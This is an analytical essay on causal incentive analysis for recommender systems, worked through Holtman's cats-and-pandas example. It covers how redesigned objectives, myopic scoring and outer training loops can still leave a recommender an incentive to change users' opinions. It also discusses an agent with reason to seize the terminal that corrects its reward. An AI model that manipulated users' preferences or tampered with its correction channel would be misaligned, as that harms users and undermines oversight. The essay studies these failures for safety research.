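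Requiring the policy to be optimal doesn't determine which figure is right, because both rules for the second post earn 0.8 clicks when they follow a panda. The rules differ only in how they treat a user who has clicked on a panda post without becoming a fan. No such user exists in this example, but the nested counterfactual creates one. To calculate the size of the incentive, an analyst therefore has to specify what the later decisions would be in a situation that never occurs.

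Both figures are below the 0.75 clicks that two cats would bring, so the recommender would gain nothing by starting with a panda post if panda posts did not change opinions. Under Carey's definition, an agent has subtractive intent to influence a variable if its optimal policy would do no better than a worse policy did, once that variable was put back to what it would have been under the worse policy. This test is stricter than the one for a control incentive, but the panda recommender meets it, since even 0.6 is less than 0.75.

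A different rule for the second post can remove the control incentive. Carey illustrates the problem with a combination lock that opens on 9-9, with a separate decision setting each digit. If the first digit is 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second, because the lock opens only if both are 9. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so it has no such incentive.

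The equivalent in the panda example is a second post that is always about cats. The best first post is then also about cats, with 0.75 clicks against 0.6. Panda fans click on cat posts no more often than anyone else, so the user's opinion after the first post doesn't affect clicks on the second.

Carey deals with this by defining several versions of each incentive. One version requires the incentive to exist whatever policy the other decisions follow, and another requires it to exist whenever the policy for the whole problem is optimal. The control incentive on $P_2$ fails the first requirement because of the cat rule. It meets the second because every optimal policy for the two-post session starts with a panda and shows another to anyone who clicks.

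In the full five-post session, the size of the incentive depends on how many opinions the analyst changes at once. It can be calculated in two ways, both starting from the 2.0 clicks that five panda posts get.

Changing only the opinion after the first post reduces the total to $0.4 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.4) = 1.04$. The second panda post gives the recommender another chance to convert the user, which limits the reduction. Letting the recommender react makes no difference this time, because with four posts left, a panda post is still the best choice for an unconverted user.

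A before-and-after diagram, however, has a single node for all the later opinions. Its decision is the whole sequence, and the natural alternative is five cats, which would leave the user unconverted throughout. Each panda post then gets a click from only 40% of the users who reach it, and the total is

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

The change of opinion is therefore worth 0.96 clicks in the step-by-step calculation, which measures the value of converting the user with the first post, and 1.34 in the merged one, which measures the value of being able to convert the user at all. Someone who compared two recommenders using a different calculation for each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

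### Whether the second post responds to the opinion

Holtman's recommender chooses all its posts as one sequence. It makes this choice before the user's opinion after the first post is formed, so the graph rules out a response incentive on that opinion. If the recommender chooses posts one at a time and receives a signal of the user's current opinion, the graph allows a response incentive on that opinion when it chooses the second post, as in the three-round table.

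Two pandas bring 0.8 clicks in both diagrams. In the same discussion, Holtman points out that a modeller can replace a path through a node with a single arrow without changing the model's predictions. He concludes that the number of nodes on a path reflects the level of abstraction the modeller chose. That is true of predictions, but the choice still affects which incentives an analyst can find.

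Whether the second post really has a response incentive depends on how the recommender chose the first post and on what else it can observe. In the three cases below, the signal reveals the user's opinion exactly.

The recommender might choose the first post at random to gather data, showing cats and pandas equally often, and then see only the user's opinion before choosing the second. A user who clicked on a panda post is now a fan and should see another panda. A user who clicked on a cat post is not a fan and should see another cat, which gets a click 50% of the time instead of 40%. Every optimal rule for the second post therefore depends on the user's opinion, so there is a response incentive. Always showing a panda second gives an expected total of 0.75 clicks, and using the opinion raises it to 0.775.

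Suppose the first post is a panda and the system sees only the user's opinion. Every user who stays for the second post has clicked on the panda and become a fan, so the policy "always show a panda" is optimal, and it ignores the opinion. A policy that shows pandas to fans and cats to everyone else is also optimal, because only fans remain. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the opinion, so there isn't one here, even though the graph allows it.

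This case matters most because an optimal recommender would choose a panda as its first post. The response incentive in the previous case exists only because the first post was sometimes a mistake.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* describes a similar gap between graph and model. An agent makes two decisions that both affect its utility, and it can observe the first when making the second. That observation is never useful, because the agent can settle on the best first choice in advance and already knows what it will be, but the graph alone doesn't rule out its being useful. The paper's criterion therefore covers only observations of chance variables. The user's opinion is a chance variable, but observing it becomes useless for much the same reason, since fixing the first post as a panda leaves nothing to learn about the users who remain.

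If the first post is random and the recommender can also see the earlier post and click, it can show more of whatever the user just clicked on. This earns the same 0.775 clicks as reading the opinion, so an optimal policy can ignore the signal and there is no response incentive.

The graph still allows one, because the signal is connected to the second click through the user's opinion, and knowing the earlier post and click doesn't block that path. But in this example the post and the click completely determine the opinion, so the signal adds nothing to what the recommender already knows. The graph doesn't show this, because an arrow shows only that one variable depends on another, not whether the dependence is deterministic.

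A little uncertainty restores the response incentive. Suppose clicking on a panda post converts only 90% of users. The other 10% will be more likely to click on a cat next, and the recommender can identify them only from the signal of their opinion. Every optimal policy now uses that signal, even if the first post is always a panda. But the gain is tiny. A recommender that uses the signal gets an expected 0.78 clicks per session, compared with 0.776 for one that always shows pandas.

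Carey says that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it, but thinks it might be provable that possible incentives are nearly always actual ones, as the equivalent claim is for statistical dependence. The panda example would then be an exception that depends on its neat numbers. Even if the claim were proved, it would apply equally to an incentive worth 0.004 clicks and one worth 0.24.

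Carey proves that if the single-decision graphical test finds no possible incentive when every other decision is treated as a chance node, then no multi-decision version of that incentive can exist. The table below covers the two-post session with Holtman's probabilities. Its "ruled out" entries therefore hold for any probabilities, while the other entries depend on Holtman's.

| Decision | Control incentive on the opinion after post one | Response incentive on the opinion after post one |
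|---|---|---|
| Both posts, as one sequence | Yes (0.8 falls to 0.56) | Ruled out |
| First post, if the second is always a panda | Yes (0.8 falls to 0.56) | Ruled out |
| First post, if the second depends on the opinion | Yes (0.8 falls to 0.6) | Ruled out |
| First post, if the second is always a cat | Possible, but absent | Ruled out |
| Second post, after a random first post, seeing only the opinion | Ruled out | Yes |
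| Second post, after a panda, seeing only the opinion | Ruled out | Possible, but absent |
| Second post, after a random first post, also seeing that post and the click | Ruled out | Possible, but absent |

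## A recommender scored on the user's original opinions, repeated over sessions

Carey and colleagues think designers can do little to stop posts from changing opinions, so their redesign keeps the changed opinions from affecting the recommender's score. The operator rewards the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks.

In the redesigned before-and-after diagram, the utility node is the number of predicted clicks, and its parents are the posts and the model. The posts still affect the influenced opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility, so the diagram rules out a control incentive on them. The recommender still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, which Everitt and colleagues rely on to keep it showing posts that people want.

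Holtman's cats-and-pandas example shows the intended effect. A model of original opinions gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click, because it leaves out the user's conversion after the first one. It predicts 0.97 clicks for five cats and 0.66 for five pandas, so the recommender shows cats, even though five pandas would actually get 2.0 clicks. In his comments on *counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman calls this a type of myopia, which makes the recommender do less to change opinions than a click-maximiser would. He adds that the recommender will still change opinions if every available post does.

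### Refreshing the model between sessions

The redesigned diagram covers one session. Users come back, though, and an operator would normally refit the model to their recent clicks, because people's tastes change for all sorts of reasons. To see what this does, treat each session as one round. For session $k$, let $P_k$ be the user's opinions on arrival, $M_k$ the model of those opinions, $A_k$ the posts, $C_k$ the real clicks and $U_k$ the predicted clicks. The arrows that matter are:

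- $P_1 \to M_1$: the first model describes the user's opinions on first arrival;
- $M_k \to A_k$, $M_k \to U_k$ and $A_k \to U_k$: the recommender reads the model, and the model scores the posts;
- $A_1 \to P_2$ and $P_1 \to P_2$: the first session changes the user's opinions, and the change lasts;
- $A_1 \to C_1$ and $P_2 \to C_1$: real clicks depend on the posts and on the opinions that the posts produce;
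- $C_1 \to M_2$ and $A_1 \to M_2$: the operator refits the model to the record of posts and clicks.

These arrows contain the path

$$A_1 \to P_2 \to C_1 \to M_2 \to U_2.$$

If the recommender maximises $U_1 + U_2$, its first session therefore admits a control incentive on the user's changed opinions. This result is not a published theorem, but follows from applying Carey and colleagues' path criterion to the first session's posts while holding the policy for the second session fixed.

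The redesign fails here even if the refreshed model is perfectly accurate. The model describes the opinions that the user brings to the second session, which the first session helped to form. The "original" opinions are now those the user held before the second session, rather than before the system first acted.

The before-and-after diagram cannot show the problem. It merges all sessions, so an arrow from real clicks back to the model would create a cycle. The modeller therefore has to leave out the refresh, and without it the diagram shows no control incentive.

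The first session can also affect $M_2$ without changing the user. If this makes $M_2$ predict too many clicks, a recommender scored on predicted clicks would be rewarded for causing the error, whereas one scored on real clicks would lose by acting on it.

### Two sessions in numbers

The totals below show the size of the restored incentive. They are calculated from Holtman's cat-and-panda probabilities, assuming that nobody starts as a panda fan, every user returns for a second session of five posts, fans remain fans between sessions, and the refreshed model identifies fans correctly.

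Showing only cats scores $31/32$ in each session, or 1.94 in total.

Now suppose that the first session opens with one panda and continues with four cats. The model still describes an unconverted user, so the session scores

$$0.4 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) = 0.775.$$

That is 0.19 less than five cats would score. But 40% of users clicked on the panda and return as fans. The refreshed model predicts five clicks from each of them if the recommender shows five pandas. The other 60% see cats, so the second session scores

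$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 2.58,$$

and the total is 3.36.

| First session | Score in session 1 | Score in session 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cats | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| One panda, then four cats | 0.78 | 2.58 | 3.36 |
| Two pandas, then three cats | 0.70 | 2.58 | 3.28 |
| Five pandas | 0.66 | 2.58 | 3.24 |

No plan scores higher than showing one panda and then only cats. Each cat shown before the panda halves the number of users who reach the panda. After the panda, cats score better for the rest of the session because the model doesn't yet reflect the conversion.

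If the panda had left opinions unchanged, and the model had recorded this correctly, the same plan would score only 1.74, less than showing cats alone. So the change of opinion adds 1.61 predicted clicks, and without it the recommender would have no incentive to show the panda.

The model does have to detect the conversion. In the best plan, a new fan sees only cats for the rest of the session, and fans click on cats no more often than anyone else, so the only evidence of the conversion is the click on the panda. If an operator's model needs evidence of how a fan behaves, those cats provide none, but the recommender could provide it by showing a second panda. This reduces its predicted clicks by less than 0.08, as the third row shows.

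The result can hold even if some users don't return. If each user returns with the same probability, opening with a panda is the better choice once that probability exceeds about 12%. If every user returned, it would be the better choice even if only 17% of new users clicked on the first panda.

The redesign still does some good, because in the last session it shows cats to the users it has failed to convert, while a click-maximising recommender would show them pandas again. After two sessions, 40% of users are fans under the redesign and 64% under click maximisation. If there were a third session, however, the redesigned recommender would also start the second with a panda for anyone not yet converted. The redesign prevents only the last attempt to convert users, however many sessions there are.

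### Learning original opinions from click data

So far the model has been accurate about opinions at the start of each session. If it isn't, the redesign can fail in the first session. Carey and colleagues require that the click prediction leave out the effect of changed opinions. They suggest a model that assumes independence between posts, or one that learns from data in which each user was shown a single post. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it alone.

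These suggestions are not equally safe. Suppose that the operator has records of past sessions in which new users saw five pandas. There are three ways to learn from them:

- A model that predicts the total for a whole sequence learns that five pandas get 2.0 clicks. The recommender then shows pandas, exactly as if the operator had never changed the objective.
- A model that assumes independence but pools all the posts learns that pandas get clicks 77% of the time, because converted users saw most of them. It predicts 2.4 clicks for five pandas, which is even more than they really get.
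- A model that uses only the first post each user ever saw learns the correct figure of 40%.

Only the last model works, and it discards most of the data. Holtman makes this objection in his comments, where he says that posts can't validly be assumed independent in practice, and that learning from one post per user would work but might make recommendations much worse.

He also doubts that an operator could build an accurate model of one person's original opinions from that person's past clicks. Real systems have to combine data from many users, for example by sorting them into interest groups. Some people in a group will be new and others will have used the site for years, so the group's average mixes original opinions with influenced ones, and the two are then very difficult to separate.

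*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies the same weakness using a diagram that has a second node for each variable, representing the rule that produces its value. An arrow from one rule node to another means that changing the first rule would change the second. If the operator trains the click predictor on past user data, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, which would in turn change the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how posts influence people, and the redesigned diagram doesn't show this.

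The paper accepts that the designers probably had a different predictor in mind, but both predictors fit the same diagram. It concludes that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no rule other than an agent's policy depends on another rule. This failure is separate from the two-session one because it can occur without a second session or planning ahead.

### When another variable tracks the changed opinion

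Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the redesign may fail even if the operator tries to score the algorithm on users' original opinions. In their example, a mobile game sells weapons, and an algorithm chooses each new player's first opponent and earns money when the player buys something. If a skilled opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may credit the weapon for the win and buy it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the operator scores the algorithm on what they would have bought with their original ranking of the weapons.

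Scoring on the user's original opinions works if the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player how to use a sword. Only the one with the flashy sword changes how the player ranks the swords, and the score doesn't count that change. The algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

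Now replace the flashy sword with an equally showy mace. A player who loses to the mace overrates it, but also starts to learn how to use one. In the algorithm's data, these two changes always occur together. It never sees a player who has learned about maces and kept the original ranking, yet this is the player whose purchases it has to predict. The data fit two explanations equally well:

1. Players buy the mace because they rank it higher. Restoring the original ranking then removes the predicted sale, as the operator intended.
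2. Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. Restoring the original ranking then changes nothing, and the algorithm goes on choosing opponents with maces.

More data might include a few players who separate the two variables, but Armstrong and Gorman expect such players to be unusual. For example, an artist might never notice which weapon is stronger and buy the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then treat all players according to what this artist did.

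In the comments, the designers of the objective agreed that such side effects are possible, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said they had added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to make the distinction clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

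The reply supports the definition but not the redesign. Under the second explanation, the predicted purchases depend on the player's knowledge, and the choice of opponent affects that knowledge. A diagram with a node for knowledge would therefore show a control incentive on it. The theorem is still correct, since there is no such incentive on the ranking itself, but the player is still misled. An operator could test the explanations by teaching some players to use a mace without having them lose to one. The equivalent experiment would be much harder for a recommender's operator, because reading about a subject usually changes both what people know and what they think.

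### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest way to stop the two-session failure is to fit the model to the user's opinions when they first arrive and then freeze it. This deletes the arrows into $M_2$ and scores both sessions with $M_1$. The recommender then has no control incentive on later opinions, however many sessions it plans for.

Freezing also removes the response incentive on those opinions. Suppose a user becomes a panda fan after watching a documentary. The frozen model still predicts that cats will do better, so the recommender shows cats and gets 0.97 real clicks, when pandas would have got 5. Giving the recommender a fresh signal of the user's opinions wouldn't help, because nothing in that signal affects its score.

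Another repair is to refresh the model but score each session alone. The path from the first session's posts still reaches $U_2$, but $U_2$ no longer counts towards the choice of those posts. The recommender shows cats first, since 0.97 is more than 0.78, and can switch to pandas in the next session for anyone who has independently become a panda fan. However, it also gives up harmless kinds of planning ahead, such as using a post today to find out what the user would enjoy tomorrow.

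The operator must also keep later sessions out of the score completely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, however long it runs. A recommender of this kind with a two-session horizon would always expect one more session, so it would open every session with a panda for unconverted users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that an outer training loop can reveal an incentive that a short-sighted learning algorithm had hidden. An operator who scores sessions separately but keeps whichever version of the recommender does best over a month has such an outer loop.

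The most flexible repair is the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, which counts an action's effect on reward only along permitted paths. Their diagram separates delicate state, such as preferences, from the rest. The objective scores an action $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

the utility that results if the agent takes $a$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $Z$ develops as it would have done under a default action $\bar a$. This is a nested counterfactual like the one that defines a control incentive, but here it serves as the training target. The agent can still plan to earn users' loyalty over many sessions, because loyalty is outside $Z$.

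Nobody can observe a user who sees one set of posts and develops the opinions that another set would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify the effects of such a combination beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. To estimate the default course of $Z$, they suggest simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how preferences normally change, or assuming that preferences stay as they are now. They count a frozen preference model as an example of the last method.

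"As they are now" can still allow the model to change between decisions. In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with the path-specific objective assumes that the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. Applied to the panda example, this method shows cats in the first session, then shows pandas in the second to anyone who has independently become a panda fan.

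Holtman proposes a similar design for an agent that takes many actions. People can correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. An ordinary planner would have a reason to seize the terminal, because it could enter a function that awards $10^{10000}$ points, more than it would get for making ten paperclips. Holtman therefore separates the real world from a "planning world", a deliberately false model that the agent uses to choose its actions. In this model, the current reward function scores every future step, and later signals from the terminal affect neither rewards nor actions. The agent builds a new planning world at each real step, so it obeys corrections when they arrive but has no incentive to cause or prevent them.

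For a recommender, the opinion model would replace the terminal's signal. The operator would update the model before every session, and the recommender would score all its planned sessions with the latest version. Holtman warns that his agent is indifferent only to the signal, and might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. A recommender could likewise have reason to change the user's opinions if doing so affected something else in its score, such as how often the user returns.

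| Objective | Control incentive on opinions after session 1 | Posts in session 1 | Posts in session 2 for a user who became a fan independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed model, sessions added together | Yes, worth 1.61 predicted clicks | One panda, then cats | Pandas |
| Frozen model | Ruled out | Cats | Cats |
| Refreshed model, each session scored alone | Ruled out | Cats | Pandas |
| Path-specific, with opinions held as they are now | Ruled out | Cats | Pandas |

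Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All users grew more interested in whatever articles they saw. A population of recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training process replaced the worst with copies of the best. Farquhar's team changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed their default course.

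All three ways of estimating that course reduced the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The trusted-policy method did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers had intended. But preferences still drifted, and drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

The researchers also had direct access to every simulated user's preferences, which a real operator lacks. They acknowledge that psychological states can be hard to observe, and that deciding which ones count as delicate is an ethical choice. Their method also assumes that preferences are "stable", meaning that influence is unlikely to do harm when the agent has no incentive to exert it. They connect this assumption to Armstrong and Gorman's objection and say that the assumption seems hard to prove for any real system.

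## A recommender scored one round at a time and retrained on its own data

An operator who scores each session separately gives the recommender no reward for changing opinions between sessions. The operator can go further and score every post separately. A myopic objective scores each decision only on the reward from its own round, so if each post is a round, the recommender picks a post to get a click on that post, regardless of what happens afterwards. Whether this removes the control incentive depends on how long a round lasts and whether some other process adds up results across rounds.

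### One post, one click

In the three-round diagram, the first post $A_1$ can change the user's later preferences $P_2$ and $P_3$, which affect the clicks $C_2$ and $C_3$. Under a myopic objective, those later clicks don't count towards the choice of the first post, so in the analysis of $A_1$ only $C_1$ remains a utility node, and $C_2$ and $C_3$ become chance nodes. No path leads from $A_1$ through a preference node to $C_1$, because each click depends on the preferences the user had when the post appeared.

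The same is true of the other posts, so no post has a control incentive on any preference. The response incentives remain possible, since the post most likely to get a click now still depends on what the user likes now. These results follow from the single-decision criteria, with the rules for the other posts held fixed, but they are not a published theorem.

The blind diagram, which merges all preferences into one node $P$ and drops the arrow from $P$ to the posts, gives the opposite result. It contains the path posts → $P$ → clicks, so it admits a control incentive. But in the step-by-step diagram, the arrow from a post ends at $P_{t+1}$, while the arrow to that post's click starts at $P_t$. Merging the two nodes joins these arrows into a path that runs backwards in time, as if tomorrow's preferences could affect today's click, so the recommender doesn't actually have the control incentive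 that the collapsed diagram shows.

The blind diagram's "yes" was correct for a recommender that maximises total clicks, because a change in $P_{t+1}$ affects $C_{t+1}$, which counts towards the total. The myopic recommender has the same users and posts and differs only in how it is scored. A diagram with a single node for all clicks cannot show that difference, because it does not show which click counts towards the score for which post.

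### How long a round lasts

The myopic result requires the click to come before the change of opinion. In the one-post recommender used to introduce the criteria, the click depended on the user's opinion after the post, so the later opinion admitted a control incentive even with only one round. Either timing is plausible. A user normally clicks on a headline before reading the article, so the article cannot affect that click. But if the operator scores a forty-minute video by how long the user watches, the first ten minutes can change what the user thinks and so affect whether they watch the rest.

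The same thing happens when a round is a whole session. If the operator scores a session of $n$ posts on its total clicks, post $i$ admits a control incentive on the preferences the user has when posts $i+1$ to $n$ appear. A one-post session has no such preferences, but adding a second post creates one set, which is enough to switch Holtman's recommender from cats to pandas. An operator could call both the one-post and two-post objectives myopic, since neither counts anything beyond the current round.

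A coarse diagram can hide the control incentive that returns. Suppose an analyst reuses the three-round diagram but lets each round stand for a session. The posts in session $k$ affect the clicks $C_k$ and the opinions the user brings to the next session, $P_{k+1}$. The diagram correctly rules out a control incentive on $P_{k+1}$, because those opinions come too late to affect $C_k$. But it has no node for the user's opinions halfway through session $k$, so their effect on clicks is hidden inside the arrow from posts to clicks.

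In Holtman's example, the recommender gains by turning users into panda fans in the middle of a session, and they are still panda fans when the next session starts. The "no" for $P_{k+1}$ therefore doesn't mean that the recommender will leave those preferences unchanged. Carey and colleagues warned that this problem can arise when one variable closely tracks another. Merging preferences can thus produce a false control incentive, and merging posts can hide a real one.

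### Retraining without looking ahead

Operators usually retrain a recommender on the clicks it has received. Let $\theta_t$ be the recommender's parameters (the numbers that determine which posts it picks) in round $t$. The new arrows run from $\theta_t$ to $A_t$, and from $\theta_t$, $A_t$ and $C_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. Each click now affects the next parameters, so a utility node has to copy it, as in the panda example.

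If the recommender maximised total clicks, the path

$$A_1 \to C_1 \to \theta_2 \to A_2 \to C_2$$

would allow a control incentive on its own future parameters. It might then pick posts for their effect on its retraining. A myopic objective rules this out too, because $\theta_2$ comes after the only click that counts towards $A_1$.

Retraining can still change users on a large scale. The following example uses Holtman's click probabilities with some new assumptions. Every user returns for one post a day, whether or not they clicked the day before. The recommender cannot tell panda fans from other users. Each night the operator retrains it to favour whichever topic had the higher click rate that day. The recommender shows the favoured topic to 90% of users and the other topic to a random 10%, to keep gathering data. No user starts as a panda fan, and the recommender starts by favouring cats.

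On the first day, users click on 40% of the pandas they see and 50% of the cats. But 10% of users see a panda each day, and 40% of the non-fans among them become fans, so the pool of non-fans shrinks by 4% a day. When a share $f$ of users are fans, the click rate for pandas is $0.4 + 0.6f$, which exceeds 50% once more than a sixth of users are fans.

| Day | Fans at start | Click rate for pandas | Favoured topic | Clicks per user |
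|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | Cats | 0.49 |
| 6 | 18% | 51% | Cats | 0.50 |
| 7 | 22% | 53% | Pandas | 0.53 |
| 10 | 79% | 88% | Pandas | 0.84 |

From the seventh day, 36% of the remaining non-fans convert each day. The recommender chooses posts by click rate, which its own earlier posts have raised, and never because of how they will change a user's opinions. If it could identify the fans, it would favour pandas only for them, and the rest would go on converting at 4% a day.

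### Choosing between versions

The choice of a post and the nightly retraining each use one day's clicks, so neither optimises over several days. But the operator might do so through A/B tests. Many operators run these tests, giving two versions of a system to different groups of users and keeping the version that does better.

Suppose the operator compares this recommender with a version that shows only cats. The cats-only version gets 0.5 clicks per user each day. In total clicks per user, it is ahead by 0.50 to 0.49 after one day and by 2.50 to 2.47 after five days, but behind by 5.00 to 5.80 after ten. The operator would therefore keep the cats-only version, which doesn't change users' preferences, after a five-day test, but after a ten-day test would keep the original recommender, which by then has converted most of its users.

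To draw this, add an outer decision node $V$ for the choice of version, with an arrow to every post, and make the total number of clicks the utility. The diagram now contains the path

$$V \to A_1 \to P_2 \to C_2,$$

and $C_2$ counts towards the total. The choice of version therefore admits a control incentive on the user's later preferences, even though no post does. With these numbers the incentive is real. If the winning version had left everyone's opinions alone, it would have got 4.9 clicks in ten days, and the operator would have kept the cats-only version.

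The operator makes this choice after the test, too late to affect the people who took part, so the control incentive concerns the users who will get the winning version. The test matters because it measures how much each version gains by changing people. A test that gave each user a single post would not measure that gain.

### Experiments with an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tested whether such an outer loop changes what myopic learners do. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner acts as if the incentive were absent, however much training it gets, and *revealed* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it behaves that way, which it may fail to do because of limited capacity or bad luck.

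The outer loop was population-based training, which Farquhar's team also used. Each time it runs, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers first used two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next round.

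The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Cooperating resembles showing the first panda, because the agent accepts a loss now for a better starting point later. An agent with a myopic objective should defect, so cooperation counts as failure here.

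Without the outer loop, learners trained by ordinary gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed, even though the objective inside each learner had not changed. The outer loop ranked learners only by their reward on the final step of each interval, but this was enough to cause these failures because that reward depends on the previous move.

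More surprisingly, some agents failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because successive moves are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a higher reward than an agent that defects. They checked this explanation with a myopic Q-learner that had no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, it would estimate an average reward of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that keeps repeating its moves mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so it can estimate as high a reward for cooperating as for defecting.

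The path criterion concerns optimal policies, and a policy that cooperates is not optimal for a myopic objective, so this result doesn't contradict the criterion. The Q-learner's value estimates attribute a reward to an action that accompanies it but doesn't cause it, so the learner behaves as if it had an incentive that the diagram rules out. An analyst who relies on a myopic objective therefore has to check the learning algorithm as well as the diagram.

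The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its action goes to the next learner to arrive. For a recommender, this would mean rotating versions among groups of users, so that a version that changes its users' preferences doesn't receive the resulting clicks. In the two tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

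The researchers then ran the news simulation that Farquhar's team later used, in which recommendations change both users' interests and how often they visit. They compared recommenders with and without population-based training in 20 matched trials, using 20 recommenders and selecting every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change when they were right over 60% of the time and less when they were below that level, apparently because weak recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

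Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. It also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other, which is doubtful when real users share posts with their friends.

The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that real posts change people in this way. It does show that a common training method can increase such changes without any change to the score. The recommender was a very small neural network from 2020. The 60% threshold may not carry over to more capable systems, but if it does, it gives no reason to expect less of the effect from them.

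### A score that already contains later rounds

A myopic score can also include later rounds without an outer loop. In the actor-critic example of Everitt and colleagues, the actor receives a score immediately for each action, but it behaves as if it were trying to control later states because of what the critic learned to predict.

In the two-post session from Holtman's example, a critic trained on immediate clicks gives a first cat post 0.5 and a first panda post 0.4. A critic trained on total clicks for the session gives them 0.75 and 0.8, assuming the best second post in each case. The actor picks the post with the higher score, so it shows a cat with the first critic and a panda with the second. The actor's diagram, in which the post affects the score and nothing else counts, is the same with both critics.

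Adding the critic to the diagram doesn't solve the problem. Carey considers this for the closely related Q-learner, making the estimate a second decision with its own utility for accuracy, and finds that the same variables pass the control test as before. The diagram still omits training, through which the effects of posts on users shape the critic's scores. An operator who scores each post on its "predicted long-term value" has a critic of this kind, even if every post is scored immediately.

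### Changing users without an incentive to

In the retraining example, a recommender with no control incentive on its users' opinions converted most of them in ten days. Carey's impact incentive covers such side effects. It compares what happens to a variable $W$ under an optimal policy with what would happen under a chosen baseline policy $\pi'$. Given a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$, there is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

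$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(W_\pi, W_{\pi'})] > c.$$

A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if it has directed paths from the decision to both $W$ and some utility. Unlike a control incentive, an impact incentive doesn't require a path from $W$ to the utility. The path from the decision to a utility is necessary because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal.

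A myopic recommender meets this condition for every later preference, since $A_t$ affects both $P_{t+1}$ and $C_t$. On the seventh day of the retraining example, the optimal post for everyone is a panda, which converts 31% of all users, while a cat would convert nobody. If $\delta$ is 1 when a user's opinion differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, there is an impact incentive relative to cats for any threshold below 0.31. On the first day the optimal post is a cat, so there is no impact incentive relative to cats. There is still one relative to pandas, because pandas would have converted 40% of users and the recommender leaves them unconverted. Whether there is an impact incentive therefore depends on the baseline, which the analyst needs to state.

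*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of myopic and long-horizon recommenders in a simulation. At each step, a user sees a list of items and picks one, and their preferences change only after the choice. With this timing, the step-by-step diagram rules out a control incentive under a myopic objective.

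Their baseline is what they call natural preference shifts, which they approximate by showing users random recommendations. If $x_t$ describes the item a user picks and $u_t$ their preferences, they measure the distance from the baseline as

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user's preferences would have been under the baseline. The formula takes the items chosen under one recommender and asks how much less the user would have valued them if their preferences had developed differently.

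The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one pushed them the same way, but less far. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' evaluation metric, the long-horizon recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a recommender penalised for moving preferences away from the baseline. In this simulation, a myopic objective reduced the change in users' preferences, but much of the change remained.

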